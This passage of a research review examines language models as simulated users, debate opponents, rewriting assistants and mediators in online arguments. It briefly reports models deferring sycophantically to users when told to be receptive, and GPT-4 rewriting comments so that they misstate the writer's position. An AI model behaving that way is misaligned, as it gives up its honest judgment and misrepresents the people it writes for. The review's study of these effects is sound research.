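In customer service, at least, simulated users are too easy to deal with. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. Only 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The simulators also tended to volunteer more information and make fewer accusations. The service model completed 64% of the tasks with people and up to 78% with simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar gap, with polite words in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of people's.

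Models playing angry people make different mistakes from models playing customers. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 human disputes with simulated ones. In each dispute, one side played the buyer of a basketball jersey and the other played the seller. All four models showed more anger than people did, generally with less variation. Someone walked away in 53% of Gemini's disputes but almost none of Claude's.

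Nudo and colleagues found that a simulated user's hostility depends heavily on the prompt. When they gave a model only a person's political leaning and asked for a reply to a post, the replies were rarely toxic. When they also included 30 of the person's own posts, toxicity rose, and Google's models produced more of it than real users did. Most models wrote replies more toxic than the typical post they had been shown.

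A designer who writes the simulated user's prompt also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much anger the mediator has to calm. If the simulated user is mild, almost any mediator will seem to work.

Simulations can reproduce some real patterns. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), simulated users with less agreeable personalities wrote more toxic comments, as real users did. But the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (-0.32) than in the real data (-0.18), which resembles the exaggeration Nudo and colleagues found.

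Other simulations get the distribution of hostility wrong. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with Voat, a real site similar to Reddit. The simulated forum was more toxic overall, but only because its opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as Voat's. Its comments, where arguments happen, were less toxic than the real ones. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), toxicity between members of the same political coalition was similar across all the real coalitions, but the simulations did not reproduce this.

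Such errors are easy to overlook because the text can look convincing. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell real Reddit conversations from generated ones, and concluded that models can write realistic discussions. Software is better at telling them apart. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, trained classifiers to separate real replies from model-written ones on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Toxicity was among the most useful clues, and on X and Reddit it became relatively more useful after the researchers adjusted the models to sound more human.

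For testing a mediator, though, how simulated users react matters more than how they sound. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's actual next message with one from a simulator. Among people who answered, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

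That simulator's responses depended more on whether the chatbot was right. It often disputed claims that a model judge rated false, even when the chatbot was agreeing with the position the simulator was meant to hold. Suppose a mediator tells Ben that the street is safer than he thinks. The simulated Ben might accept this if the accident figures were correct, but the real Ben, who was nearly hit by a van, may be angry at being contradicted whether or not the figures are correct.

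The choice of simulator also matters. Simulated users based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to being challenged much as people did, but pushed back far too often overall. After a challenge, the Sonnet users pushed back half the time, compared with 21% for people in the same conversations. Simulated users also rarely stopped replying, while people left somewhat more often after a challenge. A mediator that drives people away could therefore do well in a simulation because simulated users rarely leave.

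Simulated users who are too polite or too angry might still show the correct difference between two experimental conditions if they are wrong by the same amount in both. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to assume this. The study reran 12 well-known human experiments on simulated participants, using ten models and four ways of describing the participants. The best combination was expected to reach the same conclusion as the human studies on about 59% of the statistical tests. Effect sizes matched even less well, with no combination reaching 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. None of the 12 experiments was about online hostility, and several of the models were small, but a designer would need a good reason to expect better results with mediators.

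Using several simulators is only a partial safeguard. *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that they can share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't make them right. Training a model to imitate users may help. *TRACER* (2026) describes one that imitates customers more closely than ordinary models do, revealing information gradually and making more human-looking mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues tested four other specially trained simulators and found them no better than general models.

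### A short test procedure

Simulated users are still good for finding obvious faults, such as a bot that lectures, repeats itself or takes sides. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many versions in simulation, then having people test a smaller set. Those people should have something at stake, as in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, where participants divide 100 points among the issues in their dispute and earn a bonus for winning what they said mattered most.

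A basic test on people could then follow these steps:

1. Fix the outcome in advance. Write down whose messages count, over what period, and how to treat people who leave. Small choices can change the result. Huang's main simulator looked much less sensitive to being challenged than people did, but the difference vanished when messages such as "I meant..." counted as pushback too.
2. Include an unmediated control. Assign threads at random, and leave some of them alone. Many arguments die down without help, and the control shows how many.
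3. Include a placebo reply. In a third group of threads, post a message of similar length at a similar point, but with no attempt to resolve the conflict. For Ana and Ben, it could describe when the council meets and how to find the plans. If hostility falls just as much after this message, the interruption is probably what helped, not the strategy.
4. Have people label a random sample of comments from every group. Use their labels to check whatever program labels the rest, and do so separately for each group, because the mediator may have changed how often people say "you". Decide beforehand whether the raters will see the comment being answered. In a set of replies that Yue and Vance used, raters who saw it called 1.2% toxic, while those who didn't called 7.2% toxic.
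5. Keep the raters blind. Remove the mediator's messages and the placebos, then shuffle the threads before anyone rates them. Some comments will give the game away, such as "Nobody asked you, bot." Ask the raters to guess which group each thread came from, and publish how often they were right.

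## When the model argues with a person

A model can also argue against a person. This lets researchers hold the model's position fixed and change only how it argues. Their experiments have measured what people write back, how they feel about those who disagree with them, and whether they change their minds. In reports, "depolarisation" may mean either warmer feelings or a change of mind, although one often occurs without the other.

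### One reply in 24 versions

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked 3,303 party supporters in the US and UK to imagine posting on social media about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which participants saw as a reply from another user. The researchers randomly chose a version of each of the reply's four parts, giving 24 possible combinations. GPT-4 wrote each part from a separate prompt so that, for example, a rude reply would not also contain weaker evidence.

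The table uses invented wording to show how the parts might look in a reply to Ana's complaint about the cycle lane. The last column shows how many percentage points the better version added to the share of high-quality answers.

| Part of the reply | Better version | Worse version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "With respect, I strongly disagree about the parking." | "Oh brilliant, another driver who thinks she owns the road." | 9 |
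| Justification | "Surveys on similar streets found that most customers arrive on foot." | "It makes me so angry that people still believe this." | 6 |
| Compromise | "We clearly disagree, but I'm open to talking about it." | "We're too far apart to find a compromise." | 5 |
| Party | "You're wrong about the lane." | "As a Labour supporter, I think you're wrong about the lane." | 4–5 |

Naming a party lowered the quality of the answers even when it was the participant's own.

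Participants wrote an answer as if they were posting it, and three people coded the answers. A high-quality answer had to give a reason clearly linked to the writer's position or show willingness to compromise. It also had to avoid attacks on a party and disrespect, such as name-calling or sarcasm. This measures good debate, which is broader than an absence of hostility. For example, "I still don't agree" is civil, but it would fail because it neither gives a reason nor shows willingness to compromise.

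The coders also recorded disrespect separately, which is a more direct measure of hostility. A disrespectful reply made a disrespectful answer more likely. Offering evidence and being open to compromise each made one less likely, although neither is a matter of politeness. Both also improved the overall quality of answers, about as much when the reply was rude as when it was respectful, so a sarcastic reply that offers evidence may still get a better answer than one that is only sarcastic.

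Using all four better versions together raised the estimated share of high-quality answers from 24% to 47%. Among the roughly 300 people who actually received all four better versions or all four worse ones, the shares were 47% and 29%, respectively. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025) attributes the doubling to a respectful tone and willingness to compromise, but those two account for only about 14 of the 23 percentage points. Even the best replies received more low-quality answers than high-quality ones.

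Telling a chatbot to be respectful will probably gain a designer less than nine points, because that figure compares respect with ridicule and commercial chatbots are already polite by default. Asking an ordinary chatbot to give evidence and be open to compromise is more likely to improve its replies.

The setting was also gentler than a real thread, since nobody else read the answers and the exchange ended after one answer. Being open to compromise and not mentioning party had larger effects on people who seldom or never use social media, who are not the people most likely to get into hostile arguments online.

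### Did anyone change their mind?

To measure opinions, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues had GPT-4 restate each participant's position in especially strong terms, using words such as "must" and "fully". Participants then said how much they agreed with the statement and how certain they were. Neither answer depended significantly on tone, evidence, compromise or party.

Respect and evidence made people more open to other views. The measure of openness included whether people thought their opponents on the issue were less intelligent or didn't know what they were talking about, so it partly captures contempt. But respect, evidence and openness to compromise had no significant effect on affective polarisation, measured as the difference between people's feelings towards the two main parties.

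In the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), Anne Rasmussen, one of the researchers, says, "We see no signs that people change their minds." The experiment can't quite support that, because every participant received a counterargument. If all 24 versions had changed people's opinions by the same amount, the results would look the same. The journal article makes the narrower claim that high-quality debate is no more persuasive than low-quality debate. Researchers need a comparison group that receives no counterargument to find out whether arguing changes opinions at all.

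### A receptive chatbot and a blunt one

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel included such a group in two experiments with 1,035 US adults. Participants gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot then argued against each participant's most extreme view. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send it at least six messages.

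One version of the chatbot was blunt and avoided showing openness to the participant's view. Another used conversational receptiveness, hedging its claims and acknowledging the participant's view. A third was receptive and also practised active listening, mainly by asking questions. It might have written to Ana, "I can see why losing the parking worries you, though I think the lane could bring in new customers. When is the bakery busiest?" The comparison group chatted pleasantly with a bot about firefighters.

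Researchers usually report effects like these as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Across the two experiments, people who argued with a chatbot ended up with less extreme opinions than people who chatted about firefighters. The effect was almost the same for the blunt chatbot (0.28) as for the one that listened (0.27). This fits the earlier finding that respectful replies are no more persuasive than rude ones, but it also shows that both kinds can persuade.

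The chatbot's style did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards a person who would disagree with them on the issue, from 0 to 100, and how well words such as "selfish" and "intelligent" described that person. The listening chatbot did better than the blunt one on both measures, with an effect size of 0.55 for warmth and 0.31 for the descriptions. An effect size of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen person who talked to the listening chatbot would show a larger gain in warmth than a randomly chosen person who talked to the blunt one about 65% of the time.

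However, the listening chatbot's advantage in warmth over the chat about firefighters was only 0.23, so much of the larger figure seems to come from the blunt chatbot making people colder. The version that was receptive but did not practise active listening also did better than the blunt one, but it left people no warmer than the chat about firefighters did. Receptive wording may mostly prevent harm, and the questions may add some warmth. This is tentative because only the first experiment included all the versions.

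Participants also copied the chatbot's manner, writing more receptively to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one (*d* = 0.61). But when participants in the second experiment went on to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic in the same session, the groups' replies were equally receptive. People who had talked to the listening chatbot said they were more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29), but this is weak evidence of what they would actually do.

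### Debate or discussion

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, found that a cooperative discussion reduced dislike more than a debate only for people who were arguing against their own view. If a blunt opponent makes people colder, we would expect the same effect in people arguing for their own view.

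The study had 527 US participants, of whom 469 talked to a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay. The chatbot group imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party. A debating version of the chatbot opened with phrases such as "No offense, but..." and kept arguing to win. A discussing version used phrases such as "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground, though it did not have to give way. The researchers told some participants to argue for their own opinion and others to play devil's advocate. Before and after the task, they measured how much more favorably participants viewed people who agreed with them on the issue than people who disagreed.

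Among the devil's advocates, discussion narrowed this gap more than debate did (*d* = 0.26). Among people defending their own opinion, debate narrowed it slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Most people in online arguments are defending their own opinion, so the result in favour of discussion applies better to classroom exercises than to those arguments.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, defending one's own opinion narrowed the gap more than playing devil's advocate (*d* = 0.21). This is probably because the chatbot always took the opposite side from the participant. Ana would hear a good case for the cycle lane if she argued against it, but a fluent defence of her own parking spaces if she had to argue for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing their own view defended discourages people from reconsidering it. About 17% of the devil's advocates never managed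 to argue against the chatbot, which may have weakened the effect of that role further.

People who had argued their own side also moved further towards the opposing opinion (*d* = 0.20). The researchers estimate that this shift accounts for only about 15% of the group's extra improvement in feelings, so most of it may have come from something other than persuasion.

About two thirds of participants returned two weeks later for a second session on a new topic. Those who had argued their own side no longer showed an improvement, but the questions were now about people who disagreed with them on the new topic. Ana, for example, might still have had a better opinion of cyclists while disliking people who disagreed with her about Ukraine.

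How much the chatbot contributed is also uncertain. Among people arguing their own side, the chatbot reduced dislike more than writing an essay did, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and the essay groups were small. Those who argued their own side with a chatbot also expressed less support for democratic norms afterwards than those who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.35). Many people had started with the highest possible score, so there was more room for scores to fall than to rise. Even so, people who feel warmer towards their opponents do not necessarily hold other democratic attitudes.

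### Opponents who don't fit the stereotype

Suppose Ben assumes that every shopkeeper opposes the cycle lane, then meets one who wants it. He might think better of shopkeepers without changing his mind about anything else. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of either the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

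The researchers measured affective polarisation as warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, each rated from 0 to 100. The average difference beforehand was 47.5 points. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Main reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | -5.29 | Warmer towards the other party (+4.27) |
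| Own party, disagrees | -3.12 | Cooler towards their own party (-2.28) |
| Other party, disagrees | -3.02 | Warmer towards the other party (+2.28) |

The middle row shows why a fall in affective polarisation doesn't necessarily mean less hostility. These participants mostly came to like their own side less, which gives them little reason to be kinder to their opponents. The bottom row is less reliable because the effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Kim and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's civil tone was partly responsible.

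None of the chatbots significantly changed participants' own positions, including the two that disagreed with them. Hearing the other side does not always persuade people, especially when they have chosen the issue themselves and the conversation is short. In a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the other effects had disappeared, except that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own view.

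Participants were less satisfied with all three of these chatbots than with the one that shared both their party and their opinion, and they were less willing to have similar discussions again. Ordinary users can leave an unsatisfying conversation that a paid participant would usually finish.

People have exaggerated ideas of what the other side believes, so a typical opponent can also surprise them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people talk to chatbots that represented an ordinary member of the other party. The participants' task was to learn how the other side thought, not to win an argument. In one study, Democrats who spent ten minutes with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 for those who had chatted about cats and dogs. In a new sample, the gain was similar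 immediately afterwards, but most of it faded within a week (from *d* = 0.46 to 0.05).

The Republican chatbot expressed less concern about the environment than real Republicans did, but it still gave Democrats a more accurate picture of Republicans' views than they had started with. When the researchers analysed the conversations, they found that these chatbots differed from those in the comparison groups more in the information they gave than in their friendliness.

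Another of the studies had participants choose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and contemplating their own death for three minutes, and they had to do whichever they chose. After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs. A binding choice is better evidence than a stated willingness to talk, but it doesn't show that the conversations went any better.

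### Opinions that moved without much warmth

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) explicitly instructed a chatbot to change people's opinions. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated on a seven-point scale how much the US should support Ukraine, from ending support entirely to doing whatever it took for Ukraine to win. Walter left out anyone who chose the midpoint, keeping support at its current level. The chatbot then had six minutes to move people towards that midpoint, using a set of fact-checked arguments. A comparison chatbot discussed the same subject, but Walter instructed it to make people more confident in the view they already held.

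People who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended up about 0.39 steps closer to the midpoint than the comparison group. Walter describes this as a reduction of 20 percentage points, but steps on the scale are easier to interpret. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative fell from 1.86 steps to 1.58, while it stayed the same in the comparison group. Most people in both groups did not change their position.

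About a month later, 70% of the participants completed another survey, which Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. The effect on opinions was still significant, and effects in this research don't usually last that long. The persuasive chatbot had reduced ideological polarisation, and people who had talked to it said they understood their opponents better. But they didn't like their opponents any more than the comparison group did, and they were no more likely to think that opponents shared their moral values.

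Walter's other experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders and a written list, all presenting the same arguments. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion. Walter reports that each method reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them.

This result is weaker because every participant received some form of persuasion, so there was no unpersuaded group for comparison. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. Because Walter had again excluded everyone at the midpoint, some of that random variation would have moved the average closer to it even if nobody had been persuaded. When Walter tested each method separately, the change was significant for the chatbot and the written list, but not for the human persuaders.

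Dislike of opponents barely changed here either. The chatbot raised participants' agreement that opponents share their moral values by about 3 points out of 100, and its effect on warmth toward opponents was only marginally significant. When participants could give part of a dollar to someone with the opposite opinion, they gave between 20 and 25 cents on average, whichever method they had experienced.

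Trying to persuade someone may even make the persuader less sympathetic to the other side. The human persuaders' own views moved slightly towards the middle, but afterwards they said they understood the opposing side less, and their feelings towards it became slightly more negative. If the same happens online, encouraging people to persuade each other could make their arguments more bitter even as their opinions become more moderate.

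*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between opinions and respect. It reports two experiments with more than 1,800 people each, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 either sent a single message, generic or tailored to the person, or held a six-turn conversation. In some conversations it argued directly, and in others it used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing.

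Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no approach was clearly better than a generic message. Motivational interviewing worked about as well as the others even though the model offered no arguments of its own. People who moved closer to their opponents' position did not typically come to see opposing views as more reasonable or more deserving of respect.

### Improving a debate and persuading someone

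These experiments suggest that the tone of a model's reply affects a person's next message, while their opinion depends more on what they hear or think through. Becoming more polite doesn't reliably change a person's opinion, or vice versa. Ana could answer a respectful chatbot politely and still oppose the cycle lane as strongly as before, or she could come to accept half the lane and still call Ben a selfish idiot.

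This may be because people judge the writer when deciding how to answer, and the information when deciding what to believe. In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, people who saw their opponent as open-minded and good at arguing were more likely to write a high-quality answer. In Walter's immigration experiment, people moved further towards the middle if they said they had learned something, had come to see familiar facts differently, or trusted the source. Enjoying the conversation did not predict a change of opinion once these factors were taken into account. These are correlations, and trust connects the two judgments, since people may also distrust a rude source. But the correlations fit the finding that a blunt chatbot and a receptive one changed opinions equally.

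A persuasive model can also use too many arguments. In Walter's chatbot conversations, people changed their views less when the chatbot used more arguments. The chatbot may have used more arguments with people who were already reluctant, but designers still have little reason to fill every reply with them.

Opinion change is the wrong measure of success for a platform that wants to reduce hostility. People can disagree without being hostile, and a model that persuades people to be moderate could persuade them of something else if its instructions changed. Rasmussen told King's College London that respectful debate is worth having "even without persuasion", and a platform could reasonably make such debate its aim.

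The table shows how the five main studies recruited people and how long they followed them.

| Study | Model | Paid participants from | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prolific, US and UK | Same survey |
| Hruschka and Appel | GPT-4o-mini | Prolific, US | Same survey |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Prolific, US | 14 days later, new topic |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | CloudResearch Connect, US | At least four weeks later |
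| Walter | GPT-4o | Prolific, US | About a month later, Ukraine only |

Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are websites where people take surveys for money. Their users have agreed to take part before the conversation starts, and nobody has just insulted them. All five models in the table have been replaced by newer ones, which may be more persuasive. None of these studies checked whether participants posted fewer insults afterwards.

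### Staying receptive without giving way

A chatbot designed to be a receptive opponent still has to disagree with the user. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that simply telling a model to be more receptive can also make it defer more to the user. Having the model settle on its own judgment before replying largely solved the problem. For Ana, the chatbot would first decide whether the lane should go ahead, then write, "I can see why you're worried about the bakery, but I still think the street needs a protected lane."

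Readers seem to value disagreement that is worded receptively. In one study, models rewrote comments telling Reddit users that they had been in the wrong, making the wording more receptive but keeping the verdict. Two hundred participants rated the rewritten versions of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person being criticized would be more likely to listen to them. For comments originally written by models, the improvement was only 0.13 points, perhaps because the originals were less harsh. The participants were onlookers, so their ratings don't show whether the person being criticized would actually listen.

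Common tests for sycophancy can penalise receptive replies because they measure features such as validation and positivity, which are also signs of receptiveness. When Isley and colleagues made human comments more receptive, the sycophancy scores rose sharply, although about 98% of the verdicts stayed the same. A designer who relies on such a test could reject the replies most likely to get a civil answer. It would be safer to check directly whether the model's position changes when the user's does.

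## When the model helps two people argue

Most online arguments are between people, and a model can help as a rewriting assistant or a mediator. In both roles, the model is supposed to leave people's opinions unchanged.

### Rewording one side of a gun debate

The best-known test of a rewriting assistant is an experiment on gun regulation that Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 Americans through a survey firm and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. Some of the latter thought the current laws were about right, so not every pair disagreed strongly.

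The researchers randomly chose which conversations would have an assistant, which only one of the two people could use. GPT-3 offered three rewordings of that person's first message longer than four words, and did so again every other turn, whether or not the message was rude.

The rewordings restated the partner's view, acknowledged it as legitimate, or simply made the message more polite. In an example from Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one person writes that guns help protect democracy, and the other types, "You are incredibly naive." The assistant's suggestions begin as follows.

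| Technique | Suggested opening |
|---|---|
| Restate | "I understand that you value guns..." |
| Validate | "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy..." |
| Polite | "I think maybe you haven't considered this..." |

Only the polite version keeps the criticism that the partner has missed something. With the other two, the rest of the message has to express the disagreement.

Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggested rewordings, or about two-thirds. Of those accepted, 40% were polite versions, 30% were restatements and 30% were validations. But elsewhere they report 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, and their counts of people who reached one, two, three and four prompts add up to only about 1,300 prompts. Both totals may be double the true figures, which would leave the acceptance rate unchanged.

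After the chat, participants answered five questions about whether they had felt respected and understood, which together gave a score for conversation quality. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same right to express and argue for their views that one wants for oneself. The table compares people in assisted conversations with people in unassisted ones.

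| Outcome | Partner, who read the reworded messages | Writer, who had the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear gain |
| Democratic reciprocity | About 2.5 points higher, rising to about 6 with four prompts | Higher, by nearly as much |
| Opinion on gun regulation | No extra change | No extra change |

The partners benefited more than the writers, as one would expect from rewordings designed to make the reader feel understood. The writers received ordinary messages in return, so they had no particular reason to feel better understood, yet they also became more willing to listen to opponents. Writing respectful messages may have affected them, but the experiment can't show why they changed.

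These gains are small. Ethan Busby, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the four-point gain is modest but similar to those in other conversation experiments. The unassisted conversations went fairly well, averaging above 0.75 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were largest among pairs who disagreed most at the start. This is encouraging for more heated arguments, but the researchers consider this evidence less secure.

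Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the intended length. The six-point figure compares that group with people in unassisted conversations of the same length. The comparison is fair if the assistant didn't affect who stayed, and the researchers' checks support that assumption.

The experiment provides little evidence about hostility itself, because the article doesn't report whether partners wrote fewer insults in reply. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the effects had lasted.

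### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiment. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which argues for tools of this kind, still relies on that experiment for its claim that rewording improves political conversations. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a current model would probably write better suggestions.

The closest later test is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), in which 711 Americans discussed controversial topics in small group chats. After each three-minute round, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. In some sessions, GPT-4o gave every participant a new suggested message whenever someone in their group posted.

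The researchers tested two kinds of suggestion. For the first, they gave the model only the user's opinion and told it to defend that opinion firmly, even if it was divisive. For the second, they also gave it the opinions of the rest of the group and told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

When suggestions took the other participants into account, people with different opinions increasingly ended up in the same groups. A measure of how strongly people sort themselves by opinion, which runs from -1 to 1, fell by 0.135 over the session. When suggestions only defended the user's own view, the measure didn't fall significantly, and the groups' opinions moved further apart. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance, so the mixing came from people's choices about whom to talk to. Those choices are more convincing evidence than survey answers about respect, although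 the whole study lasted about half an hour.

The considerate suggestions also made the discussions more positive in tone, more polite and less toxic. Even the messages that people wrote themselves became slightly more positive. People may have picked up the assistant's manner. But they also chose when to use it, so they may have saved it for difficult replies and typed easy ones like "good point" themselves. That would make their own messages look more positive without any change in how they wrote.

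In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran extra sessions in which a written reminder on the screen gave participants the same advice but no suggested messages. Tone improved a little, but people sorted themselves by opinion as much as they did without any help. People in an argument may need a suggested message more than advice on how to write one. But the reminder sessions took place months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

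### Does politeness replace the argument?

Rewording a message may make it calmer only by removing its argument. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a rewriting model purely for appropriateness, and it removed people's arguments, so it is worth testing whether assistants that people use themselves do the same.

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, by Farhana Shahid and colleagues, involved about 600 people in India and the US. Most of them only judged comments, and just 103 wrote any, about half of them with help from GPT-4. The paper cites earlier work by Kambhatla and colleagues on receptive rewordings.

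The researchers first asked what makes a comment constructive. GPT-4 wrote pairs of comments for Reddit threads that contained Islamophobic or homophobic remarks. Both comments in a pair took the same side, but one argued for it step by step, and the other acknowledged opposing views and looked for a middle ground. People chose the balanced comment as more constructive 68% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 84% of the time.

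People and GPT-4 also differed in their reasons. People most often chose a comment because it offered solutions (23% of the reasons they gave) or used better logic and facts (21%). GPT-4's main reasons were balance (25%) and politeness (24%), each of which made up 18% of people's reasons. Indians and Americans gave similar reasons. The gap between people and GPT-4 is modest, and both preferred the balanced comments. But a model that isn't given a definition of "constructive" will probably favour politeness more than its users would.

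In the writing task, participants drafted a comment and then told GPT-4 how to improve it. They could choose from five ready-made requests or write their own. One participant asked GPT-4 to "Make them sound dumb for being so bigoted." The least popular ready-made request, at 12% of requests, was to balance contrasting views and take the middle ground. Relevance, logic and politeness each accounted for 23%.

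The table compares first drafts with the final comments of people who used GPT-4's suggestions.

| Average | First draft | Final comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 49 | 73 |
| Sentiment, from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Toxicity score | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The final comments contained more of the words that signal reasoning, such as "therefore", even after the researchers adjusted for their extra length. This is some evidence that rewording doesn't leave only pleasantries, although such words can also introduce bad arguments. Two people who took the same side on the same thread wrote comments about as similar in meaning with GPT-4's help as without it. Other participants judged the assisted comments more constructive than the unassisted ones in 64% of comparisons.

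The drafts and final comments averaged 0.67 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were serious. An Indian participant wanted to protect the rights of LGBTQ people but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote in favour of same-sex marriage. Another called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". The same person wanted to abolish an exemption that lets Muslims have multiple marriages, but GPT-4 proposed writing the exemption into law. Shahid and colleagues found that such distortions were more likely when someone's position was between the extremes.

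The comment about Muslims also shows a limit of rewording, because it is closer to what Rossini calls intolerance than to plain rudeness. A rewrite either keeps the prejudice and makes it sound more respectable, or attributes to the writer an opinion they don't hold.

Participants could catch the mistakes because they saw each suggestion before posting. They accepted 62% of suggestions, edited 9%, asked for another version of 11% and rejected 13%. Some complained of "HR-sounding language". Participants' edits made the comments less positive and slightly more toxic, so the model had removed some of what they wanted to say. But accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that it kept the participant's meaning. A Muslim participant accepted neutral wording on an Islamophobic thread because they suspected their own views might be "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria".

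Argyle and colleagues anticipated the objection and used software to group the messages by topic, such as background checks, school safety and self-defence. The mix of topics was almost the same before and after rewording. The reworded messages contained more hedges, acknowledgement, agreement and positive emotion than the originals, so the assistant changed the tone as intended. Participants' opinions moved no more than in unassisted conversations, which suggests that the assistant wasn't quietly pushing a position.

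This is good evidence that the assistant didn't change the subject, but weaker evidence that it didn't soften the argument. If Ana wrote "This lane will close my bakery" and the assistant suggested "Cycle lanes and bakeries both matter," the suggestion would keep her topic but drop her argument. A stricter check would be to show readers only the reworded message, ask them what the writer wants and why, and have the writer say whether they are right.

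Rewording could also make people's arguments firmer and a discussion more one-sided, even as it reduces insults. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examines political discussion around the launch of ChatGPT and reports that language models increased ideological polarization while reducing hostility. Its proposed explanation is that models affirm what users already believe without insulting anyone. This fits the experiment by Huq and colleagues, in which suggestions based only on the user's own view moved the groups' opinions further apart.

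### When a mediator should step in

Argyle and colleagues' assistant interrupted on a fixed schedule, but a mediator usually has to judge when people need help. James Hale, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues have studied this judgment using KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes between the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the wrong jersey arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

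Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, gave GPT-4 these finished disputes one exchange at a time. After each exchange, GPT-4 rated how much the dispute needed a mediator, from 1 to 10. It could see the conversation so far, but not how the dispute ended or how the participants said they felt.

Across 1,782 disputes, GPT-4's average rating was 5.5 when the two sides failed to reach a deal and 3.2 when they succeeded. Its ratings were also higher when participants had reported more frustration, and they rose over the course of failing disputes. GPT-4 could evidently recognise a dispute that was going badly. But these averages include the last few exchanges, when a breakdown may be obvious to anyone, so they don't show how early the model could have given a useful warning.

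Models looked less reliable in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, but that study compared them with experts' decisions, whereas Hale and colleagues compared ratings with how disputes ended. A model can detect that a dispute is failing and still interrupt at a bad time.

### Who preferred the model's messages

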